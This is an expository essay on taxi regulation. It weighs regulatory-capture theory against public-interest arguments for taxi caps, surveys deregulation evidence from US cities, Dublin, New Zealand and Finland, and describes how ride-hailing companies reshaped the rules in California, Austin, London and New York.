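New York's cap made medallion owners a lot of money, but that doesn't prove the city passed it for their benefit. The best-known argument for suspecting rules that enrich an industry comes from the economist George Stigler (1971), who held that an industry usually gets regulation because it wants it, and that the regulation mainly benefits the industry. A government can keep new competitors out of a trade, which firms can't lawfully do themselves. In return, firms can give politicians campaign money, or jobs after they leave office.

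Passengers lose this contest even though they greatly outnumber cab owners. Stigler took his explanation from another economist, Mancur Olson, according to ProMarket (2021). Olson argued that a small group with a lot at stake organises more easily than a large group whose members each have little. Suppose a cap costs each of a million passengers $10 a year and gives each of 1,000 permit holders $10,000. Each side has $10 million at stake in total. But a passenger who spends an afternoon at a council hearing can save only $10, and would save it anyway if other people went instead. A permit holder can afford to help pay for a lobbyist, and an owners' association can easily tell which members haven't paid their share.

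Stigler conceded that governments sometimes impose regulation on an unwilling industry, but he presented industry control as the general rule. An essay in ProMarket for the fiftieth anniversary of his article says that he "overclaims". Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

The economist Sam Peltzman holds a milder view, summarised in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). He points out that rules with real health or safety benefits can still hurt small competitors. For example, an established drug company can bear the cost of proving a medicine safe much more easily than a new company can. A taxi cap could likewise both ease traffic and protect incumbents.

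The public-interest case for a cap starts with congestion, because empty cabs cruising for passengers slow down other traffic. If too many drivers share the available passengers, each has to work longer to make a living, and tired drivers are more likely to crash. Owners who barely break even also put off repairs and skimp on insurance. A cap limits the number of cabs and raises the income of each, which should make all of these problems less severe.

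Four questions help to tell the two accounts apart:

- Who asked for the rule? Capture is more likely if incumbents did.
- Who keeps the rent? A city can take it for the public or leave it with permit holders.
- Does the number of permits rise with demand? A cap meant to keep a healthy balance between cabs and passengers should grow with the city.
- Would a narrower rule meet the stated aim? If so, the city needs another reason to keep people out.

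The answer varies from case to case. Existing operators sometimes ask for a rule that the public also needs, and a council can set a sensible cap and then neglect it.

### New York and Chicago

New York's taxi cap doesn't seem to have begun as a favour to owners. The aldermen justified it on public-interest grounds, and many owners soon let their licences lapse.

The evidence for capture comes from later decades, when the number of cabs failed to keep up with the city's economy. *Frictions in a Competitive, Regulated Market* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Salz, 2018) found that about 97 percent of medallions were in use at some point on a typical weekday. By 2011–12 a medallion cost over half a million dollars, so other people would have paid large sums for additional permits.

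About 70 fleet companies ran 60 percent of the cabs, and their drivers paid up to $141 a shift to lease one. The city required the owners of the other 40 percent to drive at least 210 shifts a year, so some of the rent from medallions went to people who drove. But most of the rent went to owners whether they drove or not, and from the 1990s the city collected a share by auctioning medallions.

Narrower rules could have met most of the aldermen's aims. Compulsory insurance helps ensure that accident victims are paid, and a limit on working hours helps prevent driver exhaustion. The cap did not directly limit hours, and the standard single-shift lease lasted 12 hours. Reducing congestion is the hardest aim to meet without a cap, but a cap is a crude tool for it because it treats a cab at three in the morning the same as one at five in the afternoon. A charge for using busy streets at busy times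 would discourage only the trips that cause delay.

Chicago fits Stigler's theory better. Until about 1930 almost anyone could start a cab business there, according to Reason's *Cab Scam* (1985). The article credits the trade in those years with telephone dispatching, driver training and a good safety record. Reason is a libertarian magazine that favours open entry, so its praise calls for some caution, but the innovations at least show that a cab trade could improve without a limit on cab numbers.

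The standard study of what followed is *The Regulation of Taxicabs in Chicago* (Kitch, Isaacson and Kasper, 1971). Frankena and Pautler cite it, among other work, when they conclude that the pressure for taxi regulation comes largely from the industry. They also report that in 1983 a Chicago permit holder could lease out a permit for $8,600 a year and owed the city a fee of only $200, so the holder kept $8,400 before tax just for owning the permit.

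Chicago offered new licences to existing firms first, so the same owners stood to gain even when the number of permits rose. The city also let firms keep licences they weren't using, which is hard to reconcile with any public aim. It should have made the firms run those cabs or given the licences to someone who would if it wanted shorter waits, and it could have cancelled the licences if it wanted fewer cabs.

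### What a permit's price proves

Nobody would pay half a million dollars for a medallion if the city gave one to everyone who qualified, so a high price proves that the cap is keeping people out. It doesn't prove regulatory capture, because medallions would cost just as much if a council with no ties to the trade had set the same cap.

The price doesn't measure the harm either, as Frankena and Pautler pointed out. Suppose a trip costs $10 to provide, and passengers take 1,000 trips a day when there is no cap. In a city without buses, a cap that cuts this only to 950 trips raises the fare to $14. Permit holders collect $4 a trip in rent, or $3,800 a day. The loss to the city as a whole comes from the 50 trips that no longer happen. Passengers would have paid between $10 and $14 for those trips, so the loss averages $2 a trip, or $100 a day.

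In a city with good buses, a similar cap drives many passengers away. Trips fall to 600 and the fare rises only to $11. Permit holders collect just $600, but the 400 missing trips cost the city $200. The cap in the city without buses is worth over six times as much to permit holders and does half the damage. (Its passengers may still object to handing over $3,800 a day.)

Frankena and Pautler nevertheless treated a positive permit price as evidence that regulation was inefficient. *Impact of Taxi Market Regulation* (Bekken and Longva, 2003), a comparison of several countries for Britain's Office of Fair Trading, reports that the economists Cairns and Liston-Heyes disagreed. They argued that owners of valuable permits behave better because they have more to lose. Chicago's idle licences are evidence against this argument.

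Who gets the money from limiting permits is a more useful question than how much money there is. The Crown took much of the rent from London's coaches, and a modern city could do the same by auctioning one-year permits. The permits would still be expensive, but taxpayers would receive most of the gain.

### When cities lifted their caps

Another way to judge a cap is to see what happens when a city removes it. Of 103 American cities surveyed, 16 relaxed their limits on cabs in about five years around 1980, and several countries followed. The American figures below come from Frankena and Pautler, and the others from Bekken and Longva.

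| Place | Cabs | Waiting | Fares | Quality | Rules kept or added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle, 1979 | 421 to 516 city licences | Shorter for phone bookings | By 1984, an estimated 5% lower than under regulation | Median car age rose from 4 to 6 years; no reported rise in accidents | Tighter safety and driver rules |
| San Diego, 1979 | 409 to 915 by 1983 | Phone bookings: 10 minutes to 8 | Up 47% by late 1981, while consumer prices rose 51% | 82% of residents rated service good or excellent, up from 75% | Firms filed their fares; a fare ceiling applied until 1980 and from 1983 |
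| New Zealand, 1989 | Up 160% by 2001, but slightly down in rural areas | Shorter | Down after inflation, but up in rural areas | Wider range of services | Driver exams, vehicle tests, compulsory membership of a 24-hour dispatch network |
| Sweden, 1990 | Up at first, then stable | Shorter | Up after inflation, then stable | No change in customer satisfaction | Quality standards, tightened some years later |
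| Dublin, 2000 | 2,722 to 8,609 in two years | Average wait at taxi ranks under 5 minutes in 60% of hours, up from 20% | Still regulated | More customers thought taxis poor value | Driver licences and annual vehicle tests |

Passengers waited less in all five places. The results for fares are much more mixed, partly because most of these places deregulated fares at the same time.

Seattle's reformers wanted lower fares, more jobs and less paperwork for officials. The Cato Institute's *Seattle Taxis* concluded that the city got all three, along with some side effects. The economist Richard Zerbe estimated that by early 1984, fares for cabs booked by phone were 14 percent lower than they would have been under regulation, but fares for cabs waiting at stands were 8 percent higher.

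Most of the trouble was at airports. Passengers there usually take the cab at the front of the line, so a driver who cuts the fare gains very little. Fares rose and the lines of cabs grew. In Phoenix, where the state of Arizona ended its limits in 1982, cabs were soon waiting two or three hours. After a wait like that, a driver loses money on a short trip. Seattle drivers refused passengers who wanted short trips, and for a while Phoenix drivers charged a minimum of $10 to $20.

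Seattle's airport eased these problems without a cap. It set a maximum fare, raised its annual permit fee from $100 to $360 and gave short trips their own line. Complaints fell, and the city didn't have to limit cabs anywhere else.

Phoenix is the clearest American case of disappointing deregulation. Frankena and Pautler, drawing on *Urban Transportation Deregulation in Arizona* (Teal, Berglund and Nemer, 1983), report that the number of cabs rose from 250 to 325 in a year. But the largest company raised its fare for a four-mile trip by 33 percent, and the number of passengers fell by about 12 percent. Fares had been frozen for some time before the reform, so part of the increase would probably have happened anyway. In Tucson, where companies had raised fares shortly before the reform, the increase was much smaller and the number of passengers did not fall.

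Teal and Berglund argued in 1987 that deregulation had failed to lower fares or improve service. Fölster's Swedish study *Effekter av taxinäringens avreglering* (1993) reproduces their main comparison. Between 1971 and 1984, average fares rose 143 percent in 14 deregulated cities and 133 percent in seven regulated ones, while the number of cabs rose 55 percent and 10 percent respectively. A trip that cost $1 in 1971 would have cost $2.43 in a deregulated city by 1984 and $2.33 in a regulated one, a gap of about 4 percent. Paying that much more was worthwhile if the extra cabs made waits noticeably shorter, but deregulation was supposed to make cabs cheaper, and by that measure it did poorly.

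### Why fares didn't always fall

Competition for phone bookings may be weaker than it looks. Häckner and Nyberg (1995), in *Deregulating Taxi Services*, modelled a market in which customers wait longer for a firm's cabs when the firm is busier. If the firm lowers its fare, more people call, its cabs take longer to arrive, and some customers go back to a rival. A fare cut therefore wins less business than it would in most trades, and firms have less reason to make one.

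New Zealand had a related problem, because every cab had to belong to a network and the network set its fares. The Australian taxi industry's association (ATIA 2011) said that networks in New Zealand's big cities hardly competed on price. The association represents firms that would lose from open entry in Australia, but its claim is consistent with New Zealand's rules. Even so, New Zealand's fares fell when adjusted for inflation, and one study found that the gains were largest in the major cities.

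The best evidence on fares comes from Finland, which ended its limits on both cab numbers and fares in July 2018, except in the island region of Åland. Jääskeläinen, Leppälä and Väättänen (2023) used Åland as a comparison in *Effects of Taxi Market Deregulation*. They calculated what about 5.1 million trips from 2022 would have cost under the old fare formula, then compared the change in fares with the change in Åland's official fares.

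Fares fell by about 24 percent in large regions but rose by about 26 percent in medium-sized regions and 4 percent in small ones, and profits fell in all three. (The paper gives the two larger fare changes as 28 and 23 percent because it treats differences in the logarithm of the fare as percentages.) Many new firms started in large regions, where passengers could compare prices on an app and often chose a cheap cab. Hardly any started in smaller regions, and the existing firms there could charge more.

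Some of the fall in fares reflects a new way of booking, by app, because Uber and similar companies expanded in Finland's big cities at the same time as the reform. But the old licensing rules had kept these companies from operating at full scale, so passengers would have struggled to get that benefit while the cap was in place.

### Dublin opens the trade

Ireland ended its cap on taxi licences but kept control of fares. In January 2000 the government decided to issue 3,200 more licences, all to people who already had one, which is a clear illustration of Stigler's theory. But the High Court ruled that the minister had no power to reserve licences for existing holders, and by late November there was no limit on the number of licences.

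By December 2001 the number of taxis in Dublin had risen about 150 percent, partly because many drivers had switched from hackneys, cars that passengers had to book ahead. The combined number of taxis and hackneys had risen only about 49 percent.

Passengers still gained a lot. After the change, the share of people at city-centre taxi ranks after midnight who waited more than half an hour fell from 43 to 6 percent. Phone bookings remained unreliable, and researchers posing as customers failed to get a cab on 30 percent of their attempts. The share of customers who thought taxis were poor value rose from 19 to 29 percent, although two-thirds thought opening the trade had been a good idea.

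Drivers did worse. They worked 60 hours a week on average, and one study estimated that fares would have to rise 16 percent for them to make a living in 40 hours. Bekken and Longva attribute most of that shortfall to higher costs rather than lost passengers. People who had paid over €100,000 for a licence could no longer sell it, and an official panel found that some were in extreme financial hardship. Most Dublin operators drove their own cabs, so much of the extra income from the cap had gone to working drivers. A cap in such a city protects drivers' incomes much more than New York's did, at least for those who already have a licence.

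### Ten percent more cabs in Manhattan

Evidence from these places cannot settle the argument about New York. Frankena and Pautler noted that no very large city with very expensive permits had deregulated, and that hardly any of the American cities that had deregulated relied on cruising cabs. Fréchette and colleagues therefore built a model of the New York market to estimate the effect of adding medallions.

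The study used records of yellow-cab trips from about four months of 2011 and 2012, before Uber was a significant competitor. The records cover 13,520 medallions and 37,406 drivers. They show how long a cab drives around empty, but not how long people wait on the street for one.

To work that out, the researchers simulated an idealised Manhattan. Passengers appear along a grid of streets, with more of them in busy areas, and give up after 20 minutes. Empty cabs turn at random at each corner until they find someone. Repeating this with different numbers of cabs and passengers gave them a function:

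(s, w) = g(d, c, φ)

Here d is the number of passengers who want a cab, c is the number of cabs searching, and φ stands for traffic speed and trip length. The results are s, the average time a cab searches, and w, the average time a passenger waits. The trip records give s, c and φ, so the researchers could infer d and then calculate w. If the same number of empty cabs find passengers faster at six o'clock than at three, more people must be waiting at six.

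They then estimated how many people stop looking for cabs when waits get longer. They used the late-afternoon shift change, when many cabs leave the road for reasons that have little to do with demand. Comparing busy and quiet hours would mislead, because high demand itself makes waits longer. They found that demand is roughly proportional to w^(−1.2), where w is the waiting time, so a 10 percent longer wait puts off about 11 percent of passengers.

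Drivers' income depends on the share of time they spend carrying a passenger. With a 12-minute trip and a 7.6-minute search, that share is about 61 percent. Drivers in the model start a shift if the expected income beats their other options, and decide each hour whether to continue.

The researchers then simulated adding 10 percent more medallions, or about 1,350 cabs. The last column shows what would happen if shorter waits attracted no new passengers.

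| | Actual cap | 10% more medallions | 10% more, demand fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cabs working in an average hour | 6,727 | 7,361 | 7,049 |
| Passenger's wait (minutes) | 2.60 | 2.43 | 2.33 |
| Driver's revenue per hour | $40.37 | $40.22 | $39.01 |
| Benefit to passengers (million minutes a day) | 1.65 | 1.74 | 2.02 |

A modest increase in the number of cabs raises the benefit to passengers by about 5 percent. Drivers lose only 15 cents an hour, because shorter waits attract almost enough new passengers to fill the extra cabs. This weakens the argument that a cap is needed to protect drivers' pay, at least from an increase of this size.

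Owners' income from each medallion also falls by only 0.4 percent, so it is puzzling that they would fight new medallions. One reason is that real lease fees might drop, while the model holds them at the city's legal maximum. Buyers might also expect the council to add more medallions later, and so pay less for existing ones.

If fares stayed the same, the best number of medallions would be about 21,000, or 55 percent above the cap. This estimate values passengers' waiting time at Manhattan's median wage and gives drivers' gains equal weight. It leaves out traffic and pollution, which were the main public reasons for a cap.

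That omission could matter a lot, because the extra 1,350 cabs save each passenger only about ten seconds of waiting. If they also slowed traffic by 1.4 percent, a passenger on a 12-minute trip would lose those ten seconds on the way, and everyone else on the road would be worse off. A slowdown of that size is plausible. Fréchette and colleagues cite a study which found that traffic slowed by about 9 percent in some places after New York introduced a new class of green cabs. So the best number of cabs is probably below 21,000, but the model can't show whether it is above or below the cap.

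New York could also have shortened waits without adding permits. Fleet cabs spent more hours on the road than cabs whose owners had to drive them. Letting fleets run every medallion would have helped passengers about as much as adding 10 percent more cabs. But it would have moved rent away from owner-drivers, so the city had to choose between protecting small businesses and shortening waits. A single dispatcher for all cabs would have increased trips by 11 percent and drivers' hourly revenue by 5 percent.

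### How much of it was capture?

Taxi caps support a limited version of Stigler's theory. Chicago let favoured firms keep permits they weren't using, and Ireland tried to give new licences only to existing holders. New York is a weaker case, because the city had plausible public reasons for introducing its cap and did owners no obvious favours in doing so. But it then left the cap unchanged for decades, which owners had good reason to want.

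Stigler's theory less easily explains why so many cities relaxed their caps over the objections of cab firms. Many acted when the incumbents were weak. Oakland opened its trade in 1979, after its largest firm shut down following a strike. Permits there were worth only $2,000 to $3,000 at the time. This fits Olson's point, since owners with less to lose will spend less on a fight. Where permits were worth more, reform tended to need a push from outside, as in Dublin, where it took a court ruling. Kitch, who co-wrote the Chicago study, described in *Taxi Reform* how permit holders "fight furiously" against change, and discussed the Federal Trade Commission's 1984 complaints against Minneapolis and New Orleans over their taxi rules.

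Permit holders weren't the only people who wanted caps. Atlanta removed its limit in 1965 and brought it back in 1981, at 1,500 cabs. Local business leaders supported the new limit because they thought shabby cabs and complaints from visitors were bad for the city's image. Frankena and Pautler found no evidence that residents had complained. A small group still got its way over a larger one, but the small group included hotels and shops as well as cab companies.

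Atlanta also shows how a cap can undermine safety. When the city opened the trade, the number of licensed cabs soon doubled from about 700 to 1,400. Most of the newly licensed cabs had already been carrying passengers in minority neighbourhoods without a licence, so the cap had left them on the road but outside the licensing system. Poorer people also lose more when a cap raises fares or lengthens waits, because they spend a larger share of their income on taxis.

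Caps did serve some public aims. They protected the incomes of drivers who owned their permits, probably eased crowding at airports, and may have reduced traffic in places like Manhattan, where many cabs cruise for passengers. But an airport can shorten its lines by lowering the fare, and a government can limit drivers' hours directly. Dutch drivers had to log every trip on a card for inspectors to check. Traffic in dense city centres is therefore the best public reason for a cap, and a city relying on it should be able to say how much each extra cab slows the street.

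## How did ride-hailing companies get past city taxi rules?

In June 2012 two companies in San Francisco, Lyft and Sidecar, launched apps that sold rides in drivers' own cars. Uber, which had started in 2010 with an app for booking licensed limousines, copied the idea a month later with a cheaper service, UberX. The drivers had no taxi permits, which most big American cities issued only in limited numbers.

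Ride-hailing companies won legal status in most of the country within a few years, usually without any city repealing its taxi cap. According to *Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption* (Collier, Dubal and Carter, 2018), Uber first disregarded the existing rules and governments then wrote separate ones for it, so taxis and ride-hailing cars ended up doing similar work under different laws.

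### A business plan that needs a new law

*Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Barry and Pollman, 2016) uses its title phrase to mean starting a business whose plan depends on getting the law changed. Uber is an example, because ten years before the article many observers would have called its business legally doubtful at best. Carmakers have long lobbied against emissions rules, but to protect a business that was already legal.

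Taxi laws were older than smartphones, so ride-hailing companies could start by arguing that the laws didn't cover their apps. Uber reportedly ignored an order to stop operating in San Francisco, and in Paris it paid its drivers' fines. Barry and Pollman say it is hard for outsiders to know whether a company is breaking the law deliberately. They think interpreting the law correctly isn't a priority for these companies.

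Next, the company grows as fast as it can, even at a loss. Uber once cut fares by 25 percent in San Francisco and Los Angeles but paid drivers as if nothing had changed. On a ride that used to cost $20, it would have collected $15 and paid the driver $16, which was the old fare minus its usual 20 percent commission. Uber would have lost a dollar on that ride, but the lower fares brought in passengers who might complain if a city tried to ban it.

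The company then asks its passengers to complain. When Virginia's motor vehicle department ordered Uber to stop, the company sent its users the contact details of the official responsible, who got hundreds of angry emails. Uber also hired lobbyists, and within 48 hours the state's transportation secretary had told the department to leave Uber's drivers alone. In Illinois, 25,000 people signed a petition against a restrictive bill in the first hour, and the governor later vetoed the bill.

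In 2015, New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, proposed a limit on ride-hailing cars. Uber added a "de Blasio" button to its app that showed users a 25-minute wait and then offered them a petition to sign. City Hall received over 20,000 emails in five days, and the mayor dropped the plan.

*Lawbreaking as Lawmaking*, a 2024 article in the University of Chicago Business Law Review, says this kind of campaign offers overlooked opportunities for democratic feedback. That is plausible for Virginia, where passengers defended a service they had used, but less so for the de Blasio button, because Uber had made up the information people were reacting to.

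Finally, the company seeks a friendlier law, often from the state. By August 2016, 34 states had passed laws on ride-hailing.

### California makes a new category

Before ride-hailing, California's cities and counties regulated taxis, while a state agency, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), regulated limousines and other cars that passengers booked in advance. The CPUC first ordered Uber, Lyft and Sidecar to stop operating and issued $20,000 citations. In 2013 it reached settlements that let them operate while it wrote new rules.

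The companies argued that the CPUC had no authority over them. Uber compared itself to Google PowerMeter, a program that showed people their electricity use without making Google a power company. Sidecar said it helped people share rides, which state law exempts. Lyft and Sidecar said passengers' payments were voluntary.

The CPUC's *Decision Adopting Rules and Regulations to Protect Public Safety* (2013) rejected all of these arguments. Uber took the passenger's money and kept a share, which PowerMeter never did. The exemption for shared rides covered only drivers making the trip for another purpose. On voluntary payments, the commission cited its 1965 ruling that a skating-rink owner needed a permit to drive customers to his rink even if he charged nothing, because the rides brought him business.

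Ride-hailing companies won the dispute over what "prearranged" meant. A taxi trade association said the apps provided rides on demand, which state-licensed limousines were not allowed to provide. The California Public Utilities Commission decided that a ride was prearranged if the passenger had downloaded the app, accepted its terms and entered a location before the car arrived. Washington State required at least 15 minutes' notice for such bookings, and an international association of regulators had proposed 30. Either minimum would have removed the apps' main attraction, which was speed. California set no minimum, so the apps came under the state's rules instead of the cities' taxi caps.

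The CPUC then created a new kind of licence holder, the "transportation network company". The new licence was a form of quality licensing, and applicants did not have to prove that the public needed more cars. Companies had to carry $1 million of insurance for each incident, check drivers' criminal records and put each car through a 19-point inspection. They also had to report how many ride requests their drivers accepted and refused in each postcode.

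San Francisco's transport agency (SFMTA) agreed that the state could regulate the companies, but objected that the state's proposed rules were much weaker than its own. Its *Comments to the Proposed Decision Adopting Rules and Regulations* (2013) warned that a background check by name could miss anyone using an alias. The city checked taxi drivers' fingerprints against state and federal records, and its system reported any later arrest. The agency feared that people it had rejected as taxi drivers would sign up with an app instead.

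The agency also complained that the draft let companies inspect their own drivers' cars, didn't require yearly inspections, and kept the terms of insurance policies secret. The final decision added yearly inspections and made the companies publish their insurance certificates, but it did not require fingerprints or independent inspectors.

Uber welcomed the California Public Utilities Commission's draft decision on the day it came out, in *CPUC Proposed Decision Paves Path Forward* (2013). Los Angeles and other cities were still contesting the state's authority after the final vote, according to socalTECH (2013).

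The CPUC was willing to penalise Uber, so it was not simply doing what the company wanted. In January 2016 it found Uber's subsidiary in contempt for failing to comply with the 2013 rules, and its *Modified Presiding Officer's Decision Finding Rasier-CA, LLC, in Contempt* (2016) held that the subsidiary's licence should be suspended.

### Austin votes and Texas overrules it

In December 2015 the city council of Austin, Texas, required ride-hailing drivers to pass a fingerprint check. A group funded by Uber and Lyft collected more than 25,000 valid signatures for a rival ordinance without that requirement. According to JD Supra, the petition forced the council to either adopt the companies' version or put it to voters.

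Fortune (2016) reported that no major American city had held a vote on such rules before. The companies spent $8.6 million on the most expensive campaign in the city's history, according to *Uber, Lyft set to leave Texas city over fingerprinting rule* (2016). Their main opponents spent about $125,000, the Austin Monitor (2016) found, so the companies outspent them almost 70 to one. The companies lost the vote on 7 May 2016, by 56 percent to 44. Their spokesman, a former mayor, blamed the council for confusing ballot language.

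Both companies then left the city. Their business depended on recruiting drivers quickly. An analysis of Uber's own data found that nearly half of its drivers stopped driving for it within a year. At that rate, a company with 10,000 drivers in a city must recruit about 5,000 a year to stay the same size, and some applicants will give up if they have to make a fingerprinting appointment first. The companies may also have worried that other cities would copy Austin. But Uber was operating in New York and Houston, which both required fingerprinting, so the requirement did not make the business impossible.

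About half a dozen new apps, including a local nonprofit, Ride Austin, soon replaced Uber and Lyft. Many passengers used the new apps less often, according to Axios' *What Minneapolis can learn from Uber and Lyft's year-long exit in Austin* (2024). For *Measuring the Impact of an Unanticipated Suspension of Ride-Sourcing in Austin, Texas*, researchers surveyed 1,840 former Uber and Lyft users online. Those inconvenienced by the shutdown were 30 percent more likely than other respondents to switch to a private car rather than another app. The researchers warned that these results do not apply to all of Austin or to other cities, according to the University of Michigan's *Evidence that Uber, Lyft reduce car ownership*.

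On 29 May 2017 Governor Greg Abbott signed a law that overrode the rules in Austin and other Texas cities. His office said in *Governor Abbott Signs Bill Ending Local Regulations Of Transportation Network Companies* (2017) that the law would end a "patchwork" of local requirements. Companies now needed one state permit, for $5,000 a year, and had to check drivers' records but did not have to fingerprint them, Next City reported. Uber and Lyft were running again in Austin by around noon that day, according to KUT.

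Besides removing the fingerprint rule, Texas barred cities from taxing or licensing ride-hailing, setting its fares or limiting entry, as Public.Law's *Tex. Occ. Code Section 2402.003* shows. Airports kept the power to make rules and charge fees. The Texas Legislature has since extended the ban on local rules to delivery apps.

Abbott's argument for uniform rules resembled one that Illinois judges made for state number plates a century earlier. Drivers do cross city boundaries, and having to pass several background checks would be a nuisance. But Texas could have solved that problem by making every city accept the same fingerprint check.

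### London keeps Uber on short licences

Uber had less room to exploit a disputed category in London, because the city's transport authority, Transport for London (TfL), already licensed firms that took advance bookings. TfL gave Uber a five-year licence in 2012. There was no cap on these private hire cars, but TfL could refuse a licence to an operator that was not "fit and proper".

In September 2017 TfL refused to renew Uber's licence. It criticised how the company reported serious crimes and obtained drivers' medical certificates and criminal record checks. It was also dissatisfied with Uber's explanation of Greyball, software that could hide cars from officials trying to inspect them. More than 800,000 people signed a petition to save the service, but TfL did not reverse its decision.

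Uber could keep operating while it appealed, and the court would judge whether it was fit at the time of the hearing, so it had time and a strong reason to improve. It started reporting serious incidents to the police, limited drivers' hours, set up a telephone line for passengers and appointed independent directors to its British business. In June 2018 a magistrate granted Uber a 15-month licence, with conditions that included independent reports on its compliance every six months.

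When that licence expired, TfL gave Uber only two more months, and in November 2019 it again refused it a new licence. TfL had found that unauthorised drivers could put their photographs on other drivers' accounts, and had carried passengers on at least 14,000 trips. Uber tightened its document checks and began comparing drivers' faces with the photographs on file. In September 2020 a court granted Uber an 18-month licence, ruling that it was now fit to hold one despite its past failings. TfL granted it a 30-month licence in March 2022.

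TfL's threat to remove Uber from London was never very convincing, because passengers relied on the service and TfL kept losing in court. But short licences worked better than the refusals alone would suggest, because Uber had to keep proving that it had fixed specific faults. Also, no higher government replaced TfL's rules.

How much safer passengers became is less clear. The 2019 failures show that better management had not fixed the app. Uber might also have made some of the changes anyway, because it had a new chief executive, appointed shortly before the first refusal, and was trying to repair its reputation worldwide.

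### New York limits the cars

New York City kept control over ride-hailing. Uber's drivers and cars needed licences from the city's Taxi and Limousine Commission, although the cars did not need medallions. When the state legalised ride-hailing elsewhere in 2017, it left the city's system in place.

In August 2018, three years after de Blasio backed down, the city stopped issuing new for-hire vehicle licences for most cars, exempting those that were wheelchair-accessible. The freeze was meant to last a year, but the city extended it. The number of for-hire vehicles had grown from about 63,000 in 2015 to more than 100,000, and the drivers' suicides and the fall in medallion prices had made the issue much more urgent.

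The city also set a minimum payment for each trip, starting in February 2019. Its aim was to give drivers at least $17.22 an hour after expenses. The original formula was

P = (0.631m + 0.287t)/u

Here P is the minimum payment in dollars, m is the distance in miles, t is the time in minutes, and u is the share of working time that drivers spend with a passenger. The city initially set u at 58 percent.

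For a trip of 7.5 miles that takes 30 minutes, the driver must get at least $23. If drivers were busy 70 percent of the time, the minimum would be about $19. The formula therefore makes companies pay more per trip when they put too many idle cars on the street. With a fixed payment per mile, a company would lose nothing by having drivers wait.

The companies responded by stopping some drivers from logging in when demand was low. This reduced idle time, but drivers who had counted on choosing their own hours lost some of that freedom. Under the freeze, as with medallions, owners who rented out their licensed cars could take part of the gain. The pay rule addressed low earnings more directly because it required the money to go to the driver.

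### What looser entry did

Uber drivers do not have to pay to lease a medallion. To measure what this is worth to drivers, Angrist, Caldwell and Hall ran an experiment in Boston, described in *Uber versus Taxi*. They offered randomly chosen Uber drivers a "virtual medallion", which let them keep the commission Uber normally took in exchange for a fixed weekly payment.

Suppose the commission is 25 percent and the lease costs $110 a week. A driver who takes $600 in fares saves $40 with the lease, because the commission would have been $150. In a week with only $300 in fares, the lease costs the driver $35 more than the commission would have. Many drivers turned down leases that would have saved them money, probably because they disliked the risk of paying up front and then not earning enough to cover the lease.

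A 10 percent rise in hourly pay also led drivers to work about 12 percent more hours. From these results, the researchers concluded that drivers gained considerably from being able to work without a lease. Because the offers were assigned at random, this is strong evidence about how drivers prefer to pay. It does not show that Uber drivers earned more than taxi drivers, or how open entry affected either group's pay. It also helps explain why fixed charges are so hard on part-timers, as the jitney drivers of 1915 had found with their bonds.

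The extra cars slowed traffic in some places. *Do transportation network companies decrease or increase congestion?* (Erhardt et al., 2019) compared traffic speeds in San Francisco in 2010 and 2016. It used data on Uber and Lyft trips, collected from the companies' apps, and a model of the city's travel to estimate what would have happened without ride-hailing. Weekday hours of delay rose 62 percent, compared with 22 percent in the model without ride-hailing. By this estimate, the apps caused almost two-thirds of the increase. The estimate's main weakness is that it depends on the model correctly accounting for several years of growth in jobs and population.

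Austin offers a cleaner test, because Uber and Lyft left suddenly. The economist Matthew Tarduno compared traffic before and after they left, and estimated that the two companies had reduced daytime speeds by about 2.3 percent, enough to add about 13 seconds to a nine-minute drive. Across the city, the delays cost $33 million to $52 million a year. BSI Economics' *Uberralenti?* notes that the delays came mainly at midday, and that their cost was close to the value passengers got from the service. Other apps replaced some of the missing rides, so the full effect of ride-hailing may have been larger.

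Ride-hailing trips are concentrated in crowded city centres, so a citywide average is a poor measure of their effect on traffic there. Some people doubt that ride-hailing matters much for traffic, and Human Transit's *Is Ride-Hailing to Blame for Rising Congestion?* quotes Robin Chase, who founded the car-sharing company Zipcar, pointing out that taxis, ride-hailing and car-sharing together made up only 1.7 percent of the miles that people travelled in major urban areas. Besides averaging across whole urban areas, that figure leaves out the miles that drivers cover without a passenger.

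Studies disagree on how ride-hailing affects road deaths. Brazil and Kirk (2016), in *Uber and Metropolitan Traffic Fatalities in the United States*, found no link between Uber's arrival and deaths in the 100 most populous metropolitan areas. Barrios, Hochberg and Yi, in *The Cost of Convenience*, also compared places before and after ride-hailing arrived, but found about 3 percent more deaths. Anderson and Davis (2021), in *Uber and Alcohol-Related Traffic Fatalities*, used Uber's records of the number of rides in each neighbourhood to estimate that ride-hailing cut alcohol-related deaths by 6.1 percent and all traffic deaths by 4 percent.

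Both effects are plausible, because an app can keep a drunk person from driving while also putting more cars on the road. Ride counts are a better measure than launch dates, which don't distinguish a city with a handful of Uber drivers from one with thousands. But ridership also depends on factors such as nightlife and income, which can affect deaths directly. The studies do not settle whether looser entry made the roads safer.

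### Capture by the newcomer

Collier and colleagues argue that Uber shows "challenger capture", in which a newcomer, rather than the established firms Stigler mainly had in mind, largely gets the rules it wants. Passengers and drivers had little independent power, so they relied on companies or other organised groups to speak for them. Uber mobilised passengers and drivers to defend its right to operate. But drivers' interests often conflicted with Uber's on pay and employment rights, and they gained much less there.

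Ride-hailing companies could get past city rules more easily by going to the state. A company with a national lobbying budget can win one law in a state capital instead of fighting in dozens of city halls. Its local opponents also have less influence there. The people who voted for fingerprinting were a majority in Austin's election but a tiny share of Texas voters.

*Uber State Interference* (2018), a report by the workers' rights group NELP, says the ride-hailing companies borrowed this strategy from the tobacco industry and the gun lobby. It argues that mostly white legislatures were overriding local policies that helped drivers, who were mostly immigrants and people of colour. The report is advocacy, but the Texas law did take power from a city whose voters had just rejected the companies' proposal.

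Still, the companies often won without a state's help. *Uber Über Regulation?*, a study of the 40 largest American cities, found that regulators approved ride-hailing in 31 of them and seemed to prefer the new companies to traditional taxis. Many officials may simply have thought that passengers deserved a better service. The Texas law also did not protect Uber from competition the way a taxi cap protects medallion owners, since any rival could apply for the same permit.

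The stronger evidence of capture in Texas is that the law went far beyond its stated purpose. The state could have ended the patchwork of driver checks without stopping cities from taxing rides. Austin could then have used a charge on trips through busy streets to deal with the congestion that Tarduno later measured, without keeping any drivers out.

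## Who may license a robotaxi: the city, the state or the nation?

Three levels of government regulate an ordinary American taxi. The federal government sets safety standards for the car, the state licenses the driver, and the city usually licenses the taxi business. A robotaxi doesn't fit this division, because its driver is part of the car. A rule about how it drives is also a rule about how the manufacturer builds it, so all three governments can claim authority over its driving.

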